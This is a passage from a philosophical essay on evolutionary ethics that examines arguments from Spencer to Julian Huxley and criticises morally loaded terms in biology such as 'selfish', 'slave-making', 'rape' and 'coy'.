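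That is still a factual matter, since we could in principle count an elephant's activities and measure how long it lives. But Spencer goes beyond fact when he calls longer life "the supreme end", well before he asks whether long life is worth having. He does so again when he writes that the conduct of an old lion that starves because it can no longer catch prey falls short of its "ideal". Natural selection sets no ideal for lions, and one that starves in old age after raising many cubs may have had very high fitness.

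The "limit" of evolution can likewise mean either the top of Spencer's scale or the point where evolution ends up. A permanently peaceful society is the top of his scale, but he has not shown that any known process leads there. There might well be more life in total if hawks and small birds could live in peace, but that is no reason to expect evolution to move in that direction. Selection favours a trait when its carriers leave more offspring than their rivals, whatever happens to the total amount of life.

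With the words of rank replaced by his own definitions, the argument of the two chapters reads roughly as follows:

1. Some creatures adjust their acts to more ends than others do, and more effectively, and so have more life in length and breadth.
2. Humans do this more than any other creature, and would do it most completely in peaceful and cooperative societies.
3. So conduct is morally better the more peaceful and cooperative it is.

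The conclusion does not follow without a bridge premise, such as that conduct is better the more life it produces. It seemed to follow without one because we expect the highest beings, at their highest stage, to behave well.

*Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of Moore's *Principia Ethica*, contains the best-known statement of the objection that Spencer left out the step from "more evolved" to "better" and did not seem to notice. Moore thought Spencer's language was too loose to show that he believed "better" simply means "more evolved", and concluded only that some such belief must have influenced him. He suggested that the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau, whose ideal was the expansion and intensity of life, might be a clearer example of the fallacy.

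Moore also explained why people made this mistake so easily. Darwin had proposed a theory of why some forms of life become established while others die out. Humans had survived, and Europeans believed themselves higher than the Native Americans they were displacing, so people took the theory to explain how the higher survives the lower. Moore commented dryly, "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us." He used the example of the cooling earth to counter this reading of the theory.

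### Spencer's premise about pleasure

Moore's objection is not enough, because in the third chapter Spencer goes on to ask what we mean by "good". A good knife cuts, a good gun carries far and true, and a good jump achieves its purpose. He infers that we call things good when they are well adapted to their ends, and that we call conduct good when it serves the life of the agent, the agent's children or other people. He had already said that conduct evolves in these same respects, so he concludes that the conduct we call good is the more evolved conduct.

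By itself this argument is weak. A poisoner's dose may be perfectly adapted to its end, and we can call it a good method without approving of it. To get from "good at something" to "morally good", one has to say which ends are worth serving. Spencer sees this problem. He asks whether we assume anything when we call life-preserving conduct good, and replies that we make "an assumption of extreme significance", namely that life is worth living. A pessimist who thought life a misfortune would have to blame conduct that prolongs it. The ultimate question, he writes, is whether evolution has been a mistake, and we could not settle that by studying evolution.

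He then argues that optimists and pessimists agree on the test. Both judge life by whether it brings "a surplus of agreeable feeling". With this premise added, his case looks quite different:

1. Conduct is good to the extent that it produces a surplus of pleasure over pain.
2. Life, on the whole, brings a surplus of pleasure.
3. More evolved conduct produces more life.
4. So more evolved conduct is better.

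The first line is a normative claim, which Spencer states openly. The second is a factual claim, and the third is more or less true by his definition of "more evolved". Biology's role is now to identify means. Spencer had explained this role in a letter to John Stuart Mill rejecting Mill's description of him as an anti-utilitarian. Utilitarians, he wrote, merely observed which acts had turned out well, like early astronomers who recorded the positions of the planets. A developed science of ethics would deduce from the laws of life which acts must produce happiness, as later astronomers deduced the planets' positions from the law of gravitation.

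Spencer gives two arguments for the premise about pleasure. The first is that everyone already accepts it, because everyone is some kind of optimist or pessimist. Moore called this obviously false. Someone might value a painful life for what it achieved, and even universal agreement would not make the premise true. Second, Spencer asks us to imagine the consequences of our acts reversed, so that wounds felt pleasant and left people better able to work, or having one's pocket picked filled one with joy. He is sure that we would then no longer condemn assault and theft. Moore replied that this shows, at most, that pleasure is good and pain bad so far as they go, not that pleasure is the only thing good in itself.

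Moore suspected that Spencer was so confident because he took "good" to mean "productive of pleasure", which would repeat the definitional mistake with a different definition. Spencer's argument that virtue cannot be defined except in terms of happiness is some evidence for this. But, as with Bentham, the premise does not depend on the definition, and many utilitarians have held it as a substantive moral view.

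### More life and more pleasure

Moore noticed that even if we accept the premise about pleasure, Spencer's conclusion does not follow. Spencer writes as if it were enough that more evolved conduct produces more life and that life contains more pleasure than pain, since he holds that people who think the good in life exceeds the evil "must regard as conduct to be approved that which fosters life".

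Suppose one way of living supports many people and another supports few. Assume for now that every life has the same length and breadth.

| Way of living | Lives | Surplus of pleasure in each | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populous | 100 | +1 | 100 |
| Small | 20 | +10 | 200 |

The populous way of living meets both conditions, since it contains five times as much life and each life is pleasant on balance. But it contains half as much pleasure, so anyone who thinks pleasure is the only ultimate good must prefer the less populous one. Moore's point was that producing more life is only one way of producing more pleasure, and it can conflict with other ways.

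If the surplus in each of the hundred lives rises to +2, both totals are 200. Someone who cares only about pleasure then has no reason to prefer either option, but Spencer's conditions still favour the hundred lives. To defend that preference, he would have to count the quantity of life as valuable in itself. Moore concluded that Spencer might still hold both the principle about pleasure and the evolutionary principle that the more evolved is better simply because it is more evolved.

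Spencer could reject the assumption about breadth and reply that a life with ten times the pleasure is a fuller life, so the twenty people may have more life between them than the hundred. The conflict would disappear if pleasure always rose in proportion to breadth, but that is a factual claim, and a doubtful one. Spencer gives the trader's many complicated transactions as an example of civilised activity, yet a trader may enjoy the day less than someone who spends it fishing. Spencer could instead measure breadth by pleasure, which would make the two agree by definition. "More evolved" would then partly mean "more pleasant", and we would have to know how pleasant a form of conduct was before we could say how evolved it was.

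Spencer would do better to drop the claim that his two conditions are enough, and to treat the direction of evolution as evidence of where pleasure can be found. Moore thought this was the view Spencer held most clearly and most often. He allowed that it would be a valuable contribution to ethics if pleasure were the only good and always increased with the degree of evolution, but Spencer had established neither point.

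### T. H. Huxley on "fittest" and "best"

Thomas Henry Huxley, the most famous defender of Darwin's theory, criticized evolutionary ethics in *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1893, ten years before Moore's book. He remarked that writers on the "ethics of evolution" were usually discussing the evolution of ethics. He thought they were probably right that moral feelings had evolved, but he argued that immoral feelings had evolved too, so the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist. He also expected biologists to explain our sense of beauty one day, but he did not think the explanation would make anything more or less beautiful.

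In *The Theory of Evolution in Its Application to Practice* (1876), Henry Sidgwick called it absurd to make the validity of judgements depend on the stage of development at which they first appeared. His objection applies to the argument that moral feelings deserve more respect than greed or aggression because they came later. People grasped the truths of higher mathematics long after they began to make moral judgements, and those truths are among the most secure we have, but not because they came late.

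Huxley traced another error to the phrase "survival of the fittest". "Fittest" suggests "best", which has a moral flavour, but in nature what is fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. If it grew hotter, only the creatures of a tropical jungle might live in the Thames valley. Yet in the same passage Huxley grants that animals and plants have on the whole "advanced in perfection of organization", which is a ranking unless "perfection" is defined by something a biologist could measure.

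He also argued that social progress means checking the "cosmic process" (his name for the natural course of things, including the struggle for existence) and replacing it with an "ethical process" that aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". His political target was the "fanatical individualism" of people who questioned whether a community may compel its members to contribute to its upkeep.

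Huxley's lecture surprised its audience. Andrew Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893), observed that it seemed almost a retraction, coming from a pioneer of evolution, and noted that Spencer had published a letter criticising it. Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), feared that humanity would lose a fight against the cosmos. *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* (The Spectator, 1893) agreed that nature is no model for morals, but complained that Huxley had not made his own ethical assumptions fully clear.

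That complaint is partly fair. Huxley does state a normative premise, that it is our paramount duty to use whatever power we have of making things better, and like Spencer he supports it by saying that nobody doubts it. He says much less about what makes things better. He also overstates the facts when he writes that virtue is opposed "in all respects" to the conduct that succeeds in the struggle for existence. Parental care is a clear exception, and so perhaps is the behavior of Spencer's elephants, which warn the herd. If Huxley had made opposition to nature the test of virtue, he would have repeated the mistake of using nature as a moral standard. To show that we should not imitate natural selection, he needed only the weaker claim that success in leaving offspring and moral goodness often do not coincide.

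### Waddington, Julian Huxley and the direction of evolution

The idea that evolution has a direction we ought to follow returned during the Second World War. In September 1941 the journal Nature (1941) published an article by the biologist C. H. Waddington, *The Relations between Science and Ethics*, with comments by eight others, including the Bishop of Birmingham, the philosopher Susan Stebbing, and the biologist Julian Huxley, T. H. Huxley's grandson. In a reply under the same title, Waddington (1941) wrote that he agreed with his commentators more than some of them had realised.

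The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1942), in *The Relations between Science and Ethics*, published the comments he had made as chairman of a debate on the theory. He restated its evolutionary part as four propositions, which in brief are these:

1. Human social relations have changed over history, predominantly in one direction.
2. At any period they have one main cause, and changes in that cause explain most of the changes in them.
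3. That cause is people's ethical beliefs, emotions and practices.
4. An ethical belief is correct if it tends to carry social change further in the same direction, or to stop it from turning aside or going back.

The first three claims belong to sociology and psychology. Only the fourth is about ethics, and Broad pointed out that it doesn't follow from the others and isn't at all self-evident. He had deliberately left the word "evolution" out of his restatement because it was "amphibious", half ethical and half not, and suggests change for the better. Leaving it out makes the restatement effectively neutral. Few people would think, without further argument, that a belief must be correct because it furthers "a persistent and predominant direction of change".

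Broad also asked how anyone could discover that the fourth proposition was true. We might observe many good things and find that they all furthered the trend, but we would first have to recognise them as good in some other way. The trend therefore could not be our original means of telling good from bad.

Waddington's answer relied on child psychology. As Broad reconstructed it, children come to approve or disapprove of actions because of how their parents react, and this enables them to live with other people. The function of ethical beliefs is therefore to make social life possible and keep it developing, just as the function of the lungs is to aerate the blood. A "false" ethical belief is one that fails to perform its function, like an unhealthy heart. Broad suspected that the word "function" had ethical overtones of its own, and he advised critics to look at it closely. He seems to have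 been right. Beliefs that keep slaves obedient may help to hold a society together for centuries. If that society lay on the main line of development, those beliefs would be performing their function, but few of us would call them true for that reason.

The criterion would also be hard to use. Broad imagined a person of limited income who must choose between a pension for an old nurse and a better education for a gifted son. Knowing the direction of social change throughout history would not help that person decide. Waddington answered that every moral criterion is difficult to apply, and Broad replied that some are much more difficult than others. A utilitarian could at least ask which choice would make people happier. A reviewer in The Spectator (1942) worried that anyone might announce that the trend had changed and that lies now helped societies to survive. Such an announcement would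 not reverse a trend that had lasted for most of history. But a trend over fifty years may run against a trend over five thousand, and someone has to decide which counts.

Julian Huxley gave a lecture called "Evolutionary Ethics" at Oxford in 1943, fifty years after his grandfather lectured on the subject. He defined progress as the capacity to reach a higher degree of organisation without preventing further advance, and held that it is right to realise new possibilities in evolution, especially those that people value for their own sake. *Touchstone for Ethics, 1893-1943* (1947) contains both lectures.

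One objection in a later Gifford lecture, *Science and Ethics*, is that Julian Huxley's use of "higher" and "advance" shows he is making an ethical judgement, not a scientific one. This may be too quick, because a biologist could define "higher organisation" as, for example, having more kinds of cell. Some lineages may well have gained more kinds of cell and could gain more, but even with this definition it does not follow that we ought to bring about further gains.

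The lecturer's other main objection is that life on earth has no single trend. Many species have become extinct, and nobody proposes that we imitate them. Insects have flourished for far longer than humans, and anyone who calls them a poor model because they have reached a dead end is expressing a preference for change over stability. The lecturer compares this reasoning to that of a clergyman who noticed that seagulls face into the wind and concluded that we should face our difficulties, even though cattle turn their rumps to the wind. In each case people pick out the part of nature that illustrates a principle they already hold. The principle may be good, and the lecturer admired Julian Huxley's, but the evidence for it lies elsewhere.

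Despite these objections, Waddington (1960) still looked to the broad trends of evolution for a framework. He argued that humans have a second method of evolutionary advance, through teaching and learning, and that this method requires a capacity for ethical ideas. The claim about teaching and learning is substantial and may be correct, but the word "advance" needs the same check as before.

### Which versions commit a fallacy

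Moore reserved the name "Evolutionistic Ethics" for the view that we ought to follow the course of evolution simply because it is the course of evolution. This version is fallacious because its defenders must either define "good" as whatever evolution leads to or infer a duty from a trend without a moral premise. The argument of Spencer's first two chapters has this fault if we read it without the third, and so does Waddington's fourth proposition if only the trend supports it.

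Moore thought that its appeal came partly from confusing a law of nature with a temporary process. Natural selection is a law, in that certain results follow whenever certain conditions hold. Humans developed from simpler creatures because conditions on earth happened to suit that process. Under other conditions, the same law would produce simpler creatures or our extinction. People respect the process because they mistake it for a law, and they respect the law more because they associate it with a process they admire.

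One can believe that evolution has in fact been progress without committing a fallacy. Someone who values conscious experience may reasonably think a world with elephants is better than a world of only microscopic organisms. But this is an ethical judgement about the history of life, and biologists are no better placed to make it than anyone else. It also gives little guidance, because later creatures may differ from earlier ones in ways that are not improvements. We would have to evaluate each difference separately, and then we would no longer need to know which came later. Julian Huxley's position can be an ethical judgement of this kind if he defends the value of new possibilities on its own merits.

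Spencer's main view, that more evolved conduct is a sign of what produces most pleasure, is also free of fallacy. It requires an argument that pleasure is the sole good, and evidence that more evolved conduct and pleasure go together as closely as he supposed. He fell well short on both counts, but these are ordinary failings in a moral theory, and a successor could try to correct them.

Moore also accepted that the theory of evolution could help people learn which of their aims are attainable and how to attain them. He called this use humble, and complained that writers on evolution and ethics seldom confined themselves to it. T. H. Huxley kept to this use in one passage of his preface to *Evolution & Ethics and Other Essays* (1894). He warned that a society would be destroyed from outside if its members gave up all their inherited self-assertion, and from within if self-assertion prevailed.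 If he was right, people who want their society to last have a reason to look for a balance between the two, but whether it ought to last depends on what kind of society it is.

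## Morally loaded words in descriptions of behaviour

Biologists describe animal behaviour with many words that were first used for human conduct. When an animal helps another to its own disadvantage, biologists call it altruism. When ants raid another colony and carry off its young, many call it slave-making. Such words are vivid and save a long description, but they also suggest a moral judgement of the act to ordinary readers.

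Judgement seems to be part of the meaning of "cruel" and "generous". Someone who said "it was cruel, and there was nothing wrong with it" would need to explain what they meant. "Slave" has a plain factual meaning, but few people can hear it without thinking of a great wrong. "Coy" attributes a motive, a show of reluctance that may not be sincere, and we often praise or blame people for their motives.

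A word like this can lead from biology to a moral conclusion by the following sequence:

1. A biologist takes a word for human conduct and applies it to animals.
2. Biologists give the word a technical definition that leaves out motive and blame.
3. Using that definition, they find out something about animals.
4. Someone applies the finding to people, and readers understand the word in its everyday sense.

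Giving everyday words a technical meaning need not cause problems, and physicists did it harmlessly with "force" and "work". The mistake comes when the argument is applied to people and a word changes its meaning between premise and conclusion, as "superior" did in the argument about dominant males. "Superior" had no technical definition, but the words discussed here do, which makes the conclusion look better supported.

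### Altruism and Hamilton's rule

In everyday speech, altruism means helping other people for their own sake. In biology, behaviour is altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, whatever the motive. Biologists found such behaviour puzzling because a trait that lowers its bearer's fitness ought to disappear. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton showed how it could spread if the animals that benefit are relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. Selection favours an altruistic trait when

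*rb > c*

Here *c* is the fitness the actor loses and *b* is the fitness the recipient gains, both of which we can count in offspring. The relatedness of actor and recipient, *r*, is roughly the chance that the recipient has inherited the same rare gene from a common ancestor.

Suppose a ground squirrel has a rare gene that makes it give an alarm call when it sees a hawk. The call attracts the hawk's attention and costs the caller one offspring on average, but it allows the caller's sister to raise three more than she otherwise would. (These numbers are invented.) Each of the caller's offspring has a one-in-two chance of inheriting the gene, so the loss of one offspring costs half a copy. The sister has a one-in-two chance of carrying the gene herself, so each of her offspring has a one-in-four chance, and three more offspring are worth three-quarters of a copy. The gene gains more than it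 loses and will tend to spread. Hamilton's rule gives the same answer, since half of three is more than one. With more distant relatives the result changes:

| Recipient | *r* | *rb* when *b* = 3 | Favoured when *c* = 1? | *b* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 1.5 | Yes | 2 |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | 0.75 | No | 4 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 0.375 | No | 8 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0 | No | No benefit is enough |

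Biologists do this calculation, and nothing in it refers to what the squirrel wants. The squirrel may not know that it has a sister. The biologist Richard Dawkins (1981), in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, compares an animal that behaves as if it had worked out the odds to a man catching a ball, who behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations but may not know what a differential equation is.

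Hamilton's rule also does not show that a person who helps a relative is selfish underneath. It may help to explain why humans became attached to their siblings, but when a woman gives her sister a kidney, her reason is that she wants her sister to live. She could have that reason without ever having heard of genes. The philosopher Mary Midgley, in *Gene-juggling* (1979), blames part of the confusion on a negative idea of altruism, as behaviour that does nothing for the agent. In the ordinary sense, she argues, altruism means aiming to help someone, and it does not require the agent to be worse off. The woman's act is no less altruistic if she is happy to have helped or turns out to benefit from it.

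An act can be altruistic in one sense but not the other. A retired couple who spend their last years nursing strangers may lose no fitness, since they would have had no more children anyway. Their conduct is then altruistic in the everyday sense but not the biological one. A childless young soldier who dies saving his comrades because he wants to be famous acts altruistically in the biological sense, provided that his comrades go on to have children, but most of us would hesitate to call his motive altruistic.

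An argument such as "altruism in animals goes mostly to relatives, so human altruism is really favouritism" fails when restated in neutral terms. The first half becomes "behaviour that lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's goes mostly to relatives". That claim is irrelevant to the second half, which is about what people want when they act for someone else's sake. The table also does not imply that we ought to do more for a half-sibling than for a cousin.

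Even the technical sense of "altruism" is not quite settled. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins defined altruism by its effect on chances of survival, not on fitness. A mother bird that risks her life to feed her chicks, and so raises more of them, is altruistic by his definition but not by the fitness definition, because the chicks count towards her own fitness. Readers of a biological argument about altruism therefore have to check which definition the writer uses and whether the writer keeps to it.

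### Midgley and Dawkins on "selfish" genes

The best-known quarrel over a morally loaded word in evolutionary biology was about "selfish". In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins argued that we understand natural selection best as competition between genes, and he called the genes selfish. Midgley replied that genes can no more be selfish than atoms can be jealous. She took his central claim to be that humans are by nature purely self-interested, and thought he had supported it by inventing a motive for genes.

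Dawkins answered that he had defined his terms within the first few pages. An entity is altruistic if it increases another's welfare at the expense of its own, and selfish if it does the opposite, where "welfare" means chances of survival. By this definition even an oak tree could be altruistic, if it grew fewer leaves than was best for its own survival and so shaded nearby saplings less. He wrote that a philosopher may dislike the definition but may not substitute another and then call the result nonsense. He compared his use of these words to physicists' use of "charm" for a property of particles, which nobody objects to.

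He also pointed out that selfish genes do not imply selfish animals. Animals often behave altruistically, and he had offered the selfish gene to explain why. Genes that make mothers care for their young tend to survive because the young often carry copies of those genes and are more likely to die if neglected.

On this point Dawkins was right, and Midgley had misread him. *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins*, a later article, names her as perhaps the most notorious of his critics in the humanities. But she had also found a sentence to which his technical definition of "selfish" does not apply. On the third page of the book he wrote, "Let us try to teach generosity and altruism, because we are born selfish." This reads as a remark about human character, with "selfish" in its everyday sense. The theory does not support it, since genes that are selfish in the technical sense could produce people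 who are generous by nature. In his introduction to the thirtieth-anniversary edition (2006), Dawkins called "born selfish" misleading and asked readers to mentally delete the sentence.

In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, Midgley (1983) apologised for her tone but kept her objections. She argued that a word's technical sense ought to be part of its normal meaning, whereas "selfish" normally refers to a motive and Dawkins's definition leaves motives out. He could have written "self-replicating" or "competitive" instead. Physicists can call a property of quarks "charm" without causing confusion because nobody could read a sentence about quarks in the word's everyday sense, but sentences about selfishness still make sense when read that way, and many sound attractively familiar.

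She therefore thought that writers needed to do more than define the word and repeat the definition from time to time. They should also add more neutral near-synonyms, keep the word out of the title, and avoid phrases such as "ruthless selfishness", which make sense only in the word's everyday meaning. She thought even these precautions would fail once a writer turned to human beings and "returned the transplanted language to its home ground".

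Her demand that a technical sense be part of the normal one seems too strict, since "charm" does not meet it either. The point about human beings is much stronger, and Dawkins had come close to granting it. He wrote that if he spoke of a selfish elephant, he would have to state repeatedly which sense he meant, because elephants may well have feelings like our own selfishness. People certainly have such feelings, so the need to specify the sense is even greater when describing them.

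Midgley also saw why a disclaimer about morals may not help. Dawkins had said that a society based on the gene's law of selfishness would be a nasty one to live in, and he was plainly not recommending it. But a reader could accept that disclaimer and still be misled by the loaded word into believing, falsely, that conflict is the only kind of relationship open to us.

### "Rape" and "forced copulation"

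In the 1970s biologists published papers on "rape" in mallards, snow geese and parasitic worms. According to the philosopher Thierry Hoquet's *Is Sociobiology Amendable?* (2010), Estep and Bruce in 1981 and Patricia Gowaty in 1982 joined a move to replace emotionally suggestive words with strictly descriptive ones. "Rape" would become "forced copulation", and "cuckoldry" would become "cleptogamy", from the Greek for theft and marriage.

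The argument against using "rape" to describe duck behaviour is that the word implies more than an observer can establish. Madjidian, Karlsson Green and Lankinen (2013) note in *Sexual Conflict and the Dilemma of Stereotyping the Sexes* that rape in human society has social, psychological and legal implications that may have no counterpart in other animals. Rape is sex without consent, and it is a wrong done to a person. A biologist can see a female duck struggle but cannot find out whether ducks are able to give or withhold anything like consent.

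In *Watch Your Language! Racially Loaded Metaphors in Scientific Research* (2007), the ant biologist Joan Herbers later checked whether biologists had changed their usage. She searched article titles in three leading animal behaviour journals and found only one since 1982 that referred to rape in animals. The journal *Evolution* had published three articles with the word in the title, all about mustard plants. She concluded that the critics had persuaded their colleagues. This is good evidence about titles in those journals, but the word may have lasted longer in the text of articles and in other fields.

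At least one later reference work still uses "rape" for animal behaviour. The encyclopedia entry *Forced Copulation* (Schepke and Shackelford, 2021) gives "rape" as a synonym for its title term and refers to "gang rape" in birds and butterflies. The technical term was meant to keep human and animal cases apart, but the entry applies it to both, defining it as a male forcing intercourse on an apparently resistant female and including humans among the species in which it occurs.

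Schepke and Shackelford's definition of forced copulation does not fit human rape well, because it requires a female victim who appears to resist. Many rape victims are male, and a person who is unconscious or too frightened to struggle does not resist but has not consented either. Findings about forced copulation therefore concern a different set of acts from rape, whether or not ducks and people do these things for similar reasons. This matters for hypotheses that treat human rape as an adaptation. Harding's *Sociobiological Hypotheses About Rape* (1985) criticised an early version, which its proponents had developed from studies of animals, before Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer published their book on the subject in 2000.

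### "Slave-making" ants

Herbers's main concern was "slavery", a word that biologists had kept. Entomologists, and Darwin too, have used it for about 200 years to describe the behaviour of some ants that cannot forage for themselves. Their scouts find a colony of another species, and raiders carry off its larvae and pupae. When these captives mature, they clean the nest and tend the brood as they would have done in their own colony. They do not reproduce, so the raiders must keep raiding. Herbers was especially troubled by the name "negro ant" for *Formica fusca*, one of the raided species. She found the name on more than a hundred websites in 2006, including the BBC's.

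She accepts that biologists talking among themselves know the metaphor implies nothing about human slavery, but her audiences did not always know this. They often asked her about human slavery, and she had to explain that we can neither learn about it from ants nor use them to justify it. She adds that the comparison is poor anyway, because ants do not breed or auction their captives, and nothing in human slavery resembles a new queen's need to invade an established nest to get her first workers. In *Anthropomorphism*, the biologist Marlene Zuk also questions the parallel, observing that insects do many of the things people do by entirely different means, without our large brains.

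Herbers proposed "pirate ants" instead, with "captives" for the ants they take. She admits that this is imperfect too, but says she would rather remind audiences of Captain Jack Sparrow, the film pirate, than of Simon Legree, the slave owner in *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. The lighter association may be sensible in a public lecture, but it does not make the description neutral, because pirates also do wrong. "Social parasite", which biologists already use for these ants, is closer to neutral. "Parasite" was once an insult too, for someone who lived by eating at other people's tables, but few readers of a biology paper now think of that meaning.

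### "Coy" females and counts of sex-typed words

Darwin explained many differences between the sexes by competition among males and choice by females. According to Hoquet, later versions of this theory describe males as enterprising and undiscriminating, and females as "coy". A 1948 experiment by Angus Bateman seemed to confirm this view. He found that male fruit flies with more partners had more offspring, but that this was not true of females, and he concluded that females had no interest in extra matings.

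Calling females "coy" makes a factual claim as well as a flattering or patronising one, and in some species the claim is false. The primatologist Sarah Hrdy found that female langurs, monkeys whose males sometimes kill infants fathered by rivals, actively sought to mate with several males. This makes paternity uncertain, which may make infanticide less likely. Biologists who expected females to be coy had less reason to look for such behaviour. In 1875, Antoinette Blackwell complained that Darwin explained in detail how males acquired their special traits but never seemed to look for equivalent ones in females.

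Biologists have since tried to measure how far such expectations show up in their vocabulary. Karlsson Green and Madjidian (2011), in *Active males, reactive females*, examined research on sexual conflict, in which a trait that helps one sex to reproduce harms the other. In bumblebees, for instance, a male leaves a plug in the female's genital tract that keeps her from mating again. They took terms from the 30 most cited articles on the subject, and two independent researchers judged whether each term sounded active, reactive or neutral. The table that Madjidian and Karlsson Green reprinted with Lankinen contains 26 different terms that authors applied to only one sex:

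| Terms used for | Active | Reactive | Neutral | Judges disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Males | 11 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Females | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 10 |

The male terms include "harassment", "manipulation" and "seduction", and the female terms include "resistance", "reluctance" and "refusal". "Forced copulation", which biologists had adopted as a neutral alternative to "rape", is one of the active male terms. The terms split almost perfectly by sex, although the table covers kinds of term rather than how often authors used them, and the judges disagreed about more than a quarter of the terms.

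Karlsson Green and Madjidian thought the vocabulary had affected the science. Of the 26 models of sexual conflict they examined, 14 included costs to females only, 12 included costs to both sexes, and none included costs to males only. Of 145 studies that mentioned costs, well over half dealt with females only, 30 with both sexes and nine with males only. Yet males also incur costs. Some female spiders eat their mates. In the topi antelope, females attack mating pairs to gain access to a favoured male, who then loses energy fighting them off.

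Perry and Rowe (2012), in *Sex role stereotyping and sexual conflict theory*, replied that this was a misreading of the models. Only ten of the 14 models were about males and females evolving in response to each other. All ten included costs to males, as did seven others that the survey had missed. In Geoffrey Parker's 1979 model, males incur a cost for trying to mate and also lose fitness whenever females succeed in resisting them. Karlsson Green and Madjidian had acknowledged that the second kind of cost might be implicit, but Perry and Rowe answered that it is explicit and that a theory of sexual conflict has to include it. They also gave a scientific reason for studying females more closely. The most common models assume that females do best with fewer matings than males, so biologists who want to test this have to find out what extra matings cost females.

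This reply refutes most of the claim about the models. It explains less of the imbalance in the 145 studies, which may be due partly to the theory and partly to habit. Nobody has shown that the words caused it. Pollo and Kasumovic, in *Let's talk about sex*, suggest that sex roles may remain the norm in the literature because scientists think of animals in human terms. If so, the same habit could shape both the words and the questions scientists choose, and changing the words alone might not change the questions. Madjidian and colleagues also recommend doing the same experiments on both sexes where possible, and studying hermaphrodites. Both would help whatever the cause.

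Perry and Rowe advise biologists to go back to the original theories rather than draw inferences from terminology. This is good advice, but it works best for readers who can follow the mathematics. Perry and Rowe concede that phrases such as males "winning the battle of the sexes" can mislead researchers too, and they would like terms with fewer value-laden connotations.

### Whether changing the words helps

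Other biologists think the whole effort is misguided. In 2023 an article in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution* argued that the terminology of ecology and evolutionary biology helps exclude marginalised groups. It invited people to submit harmful terms and suggest replacements. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne responded on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. Some people had already objected to "fitness" as insulting to disabled people, and Coyne asked for a single example of a disabled person whom the word had kept out of biology. He noted that the article gave none. In his view, exclusion comes from past racism and its lasting effects, which new terminology will not repair.

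Coyne included a genetics lesson that shows how precisely biologists use the word "fitness". People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria. In West Africa they leave the most offspring, so geneticists set their fitness at 1. People there with no copies have a fitness of about 0.85, because malaria kills more of them, and people with two copies have a fitness near zero. In the United States, where malaria is almost unknown, people with no copies have the highest fitness.

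Coyne is right to ask for evidence. Herbers wrote that she found it hard to imagine a young black student being attracted to a field that calls parasitised insects "slaves" and "negro ants". Her worry is reasonable, but she did not measure the effect, and Coyne did not show that there is none. Herbers's report that audiences kept asking about human slavery better supports a different claim, that the word leads people to connect ants with human institutions. Midgley's reading of Dawkins is similar evidence. Although he defined his key term in the opening pages of his book, Midgley, a professional philosopher, still took it to be about motives. Dawkins answered that many lay readers had little trouble with the definition, which may also be true.

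Replacing a word also has drawbacks. A post by ProSocial World (2015) compares scientists who avoid tainted names such as "sociobiology" and "group selection" to someone who changes the family name and abandons their father when he is accused of a crime, which would be wrong if he were innocent. The comparison suits "fitness" fairly well, because the word has an exact meaning, a great deal of mathematics uses it, and a teacher can quickly correct the usual misunderstanding. It suits "slave-making" less well, because no calculation depends on the word and its analogy to human slavery is inaccurate. The case for keeping "coy" is weaker still, because the word attributes a motive that nobody has observed.

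### Thick concepts and the limits of neutral restatement

We can restate a description neutrally only if we can separate what its words describe from the judgement they express. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible for every word. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called concepts such as courage, treachery and brutality "thick", because they describe and evaluate at once. "Good" and "right" are thin by comparison, because they describe little. If someone tells us that an act was treacherous, we know that somebody betrayed a trust, which we would not know if they had told us only that it was wrong.

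R. M. Hare thought that morally loaded words combine two separable elements. Calling an act cruel describes it, perhaps as causing suffering for its own sake, and also condemns it. People who did not share the condemnation could invent a neutral word for the same acts. Simon Blackburn agreed that we should keep the two elements apart, and gave a moral reason. If some men call women "cute" and mean it as praise, a critic can explain what is wrong with their attitude only by separating it from the features they are responding to.

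Williams doubted that the separation is always possible. We call a torturer cruel, and also a guard who ignores a thirsty prisoner and a father who mocks his son's stammer in front of guests. We don't call a surgeon who operated before there were anaesthetics cruel, although the surgeon may have caused more pain than any of them. It is hard to say what the first three have in common without words such as "callous" or "needless", which are evaluative too. On this view, an outsider could not predict which acts we would call cruel next without understanding why we object to cruelty, though the outsider need not share the objection. Hilary Putnam drew a broader conclusion in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). A historian who calls a ruler cruel is giving us information, and Putnam thought we could not divide it into a factual part and an evaluative part.

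A defender of Hare can reply that we may lack a neutral word that we could learn to use. People can learn which foods a religion forbids without thinking that anyone ought to avoid them. But they can often learn such rules from a list, and there is no list of cruel acts. Philosophers have not settled the matter.

The disagreement between Hare and Williams doesn't affect the biological term "altruism", because biologists chose its definition and it does not have to cover the same acts as the everyday word. We can always replace the word with its definition and see what follows. The disagreement matters when a scientist wants to explain the behaviour that an everyday moral word describes. Suppose someone proposes that cruelty evolved because it frightened rivals, and measures cruelty by counting injuries beyond those needed to win a fight. On Hare's view, a better measure might eventually pick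 out exactly the acts we call cruel. If Williams is right, no neutral measure will do so, and the scientist must either study something slightly different or use moral judgement to decide which cases to count. Using moral judgement would make the hypothesis what the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a mixed claim, an empirical hypothesis with a value judgement in the definition of a variable.

Neither view lets the evolutionary moralist avoid Hume's law. If condemnation is part of the meaning of "cruel", then arguing that a practice is wrong because it is cruel already uses a moral premise, much as Flew said of "promise". If we can remove the condemnation, what remains is a description, and the argument needs a bridge premise. A cat that plays with a mouse for ten minutes causes avoidable suffering, but we may not want to call the cat cruel, because we doubt that it understands what it is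 doing to the mouse. More observation might show whether the cat understands, but not why its understanding should matter to our verdict.

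## Accounts of how morality evolved that assume what morality is

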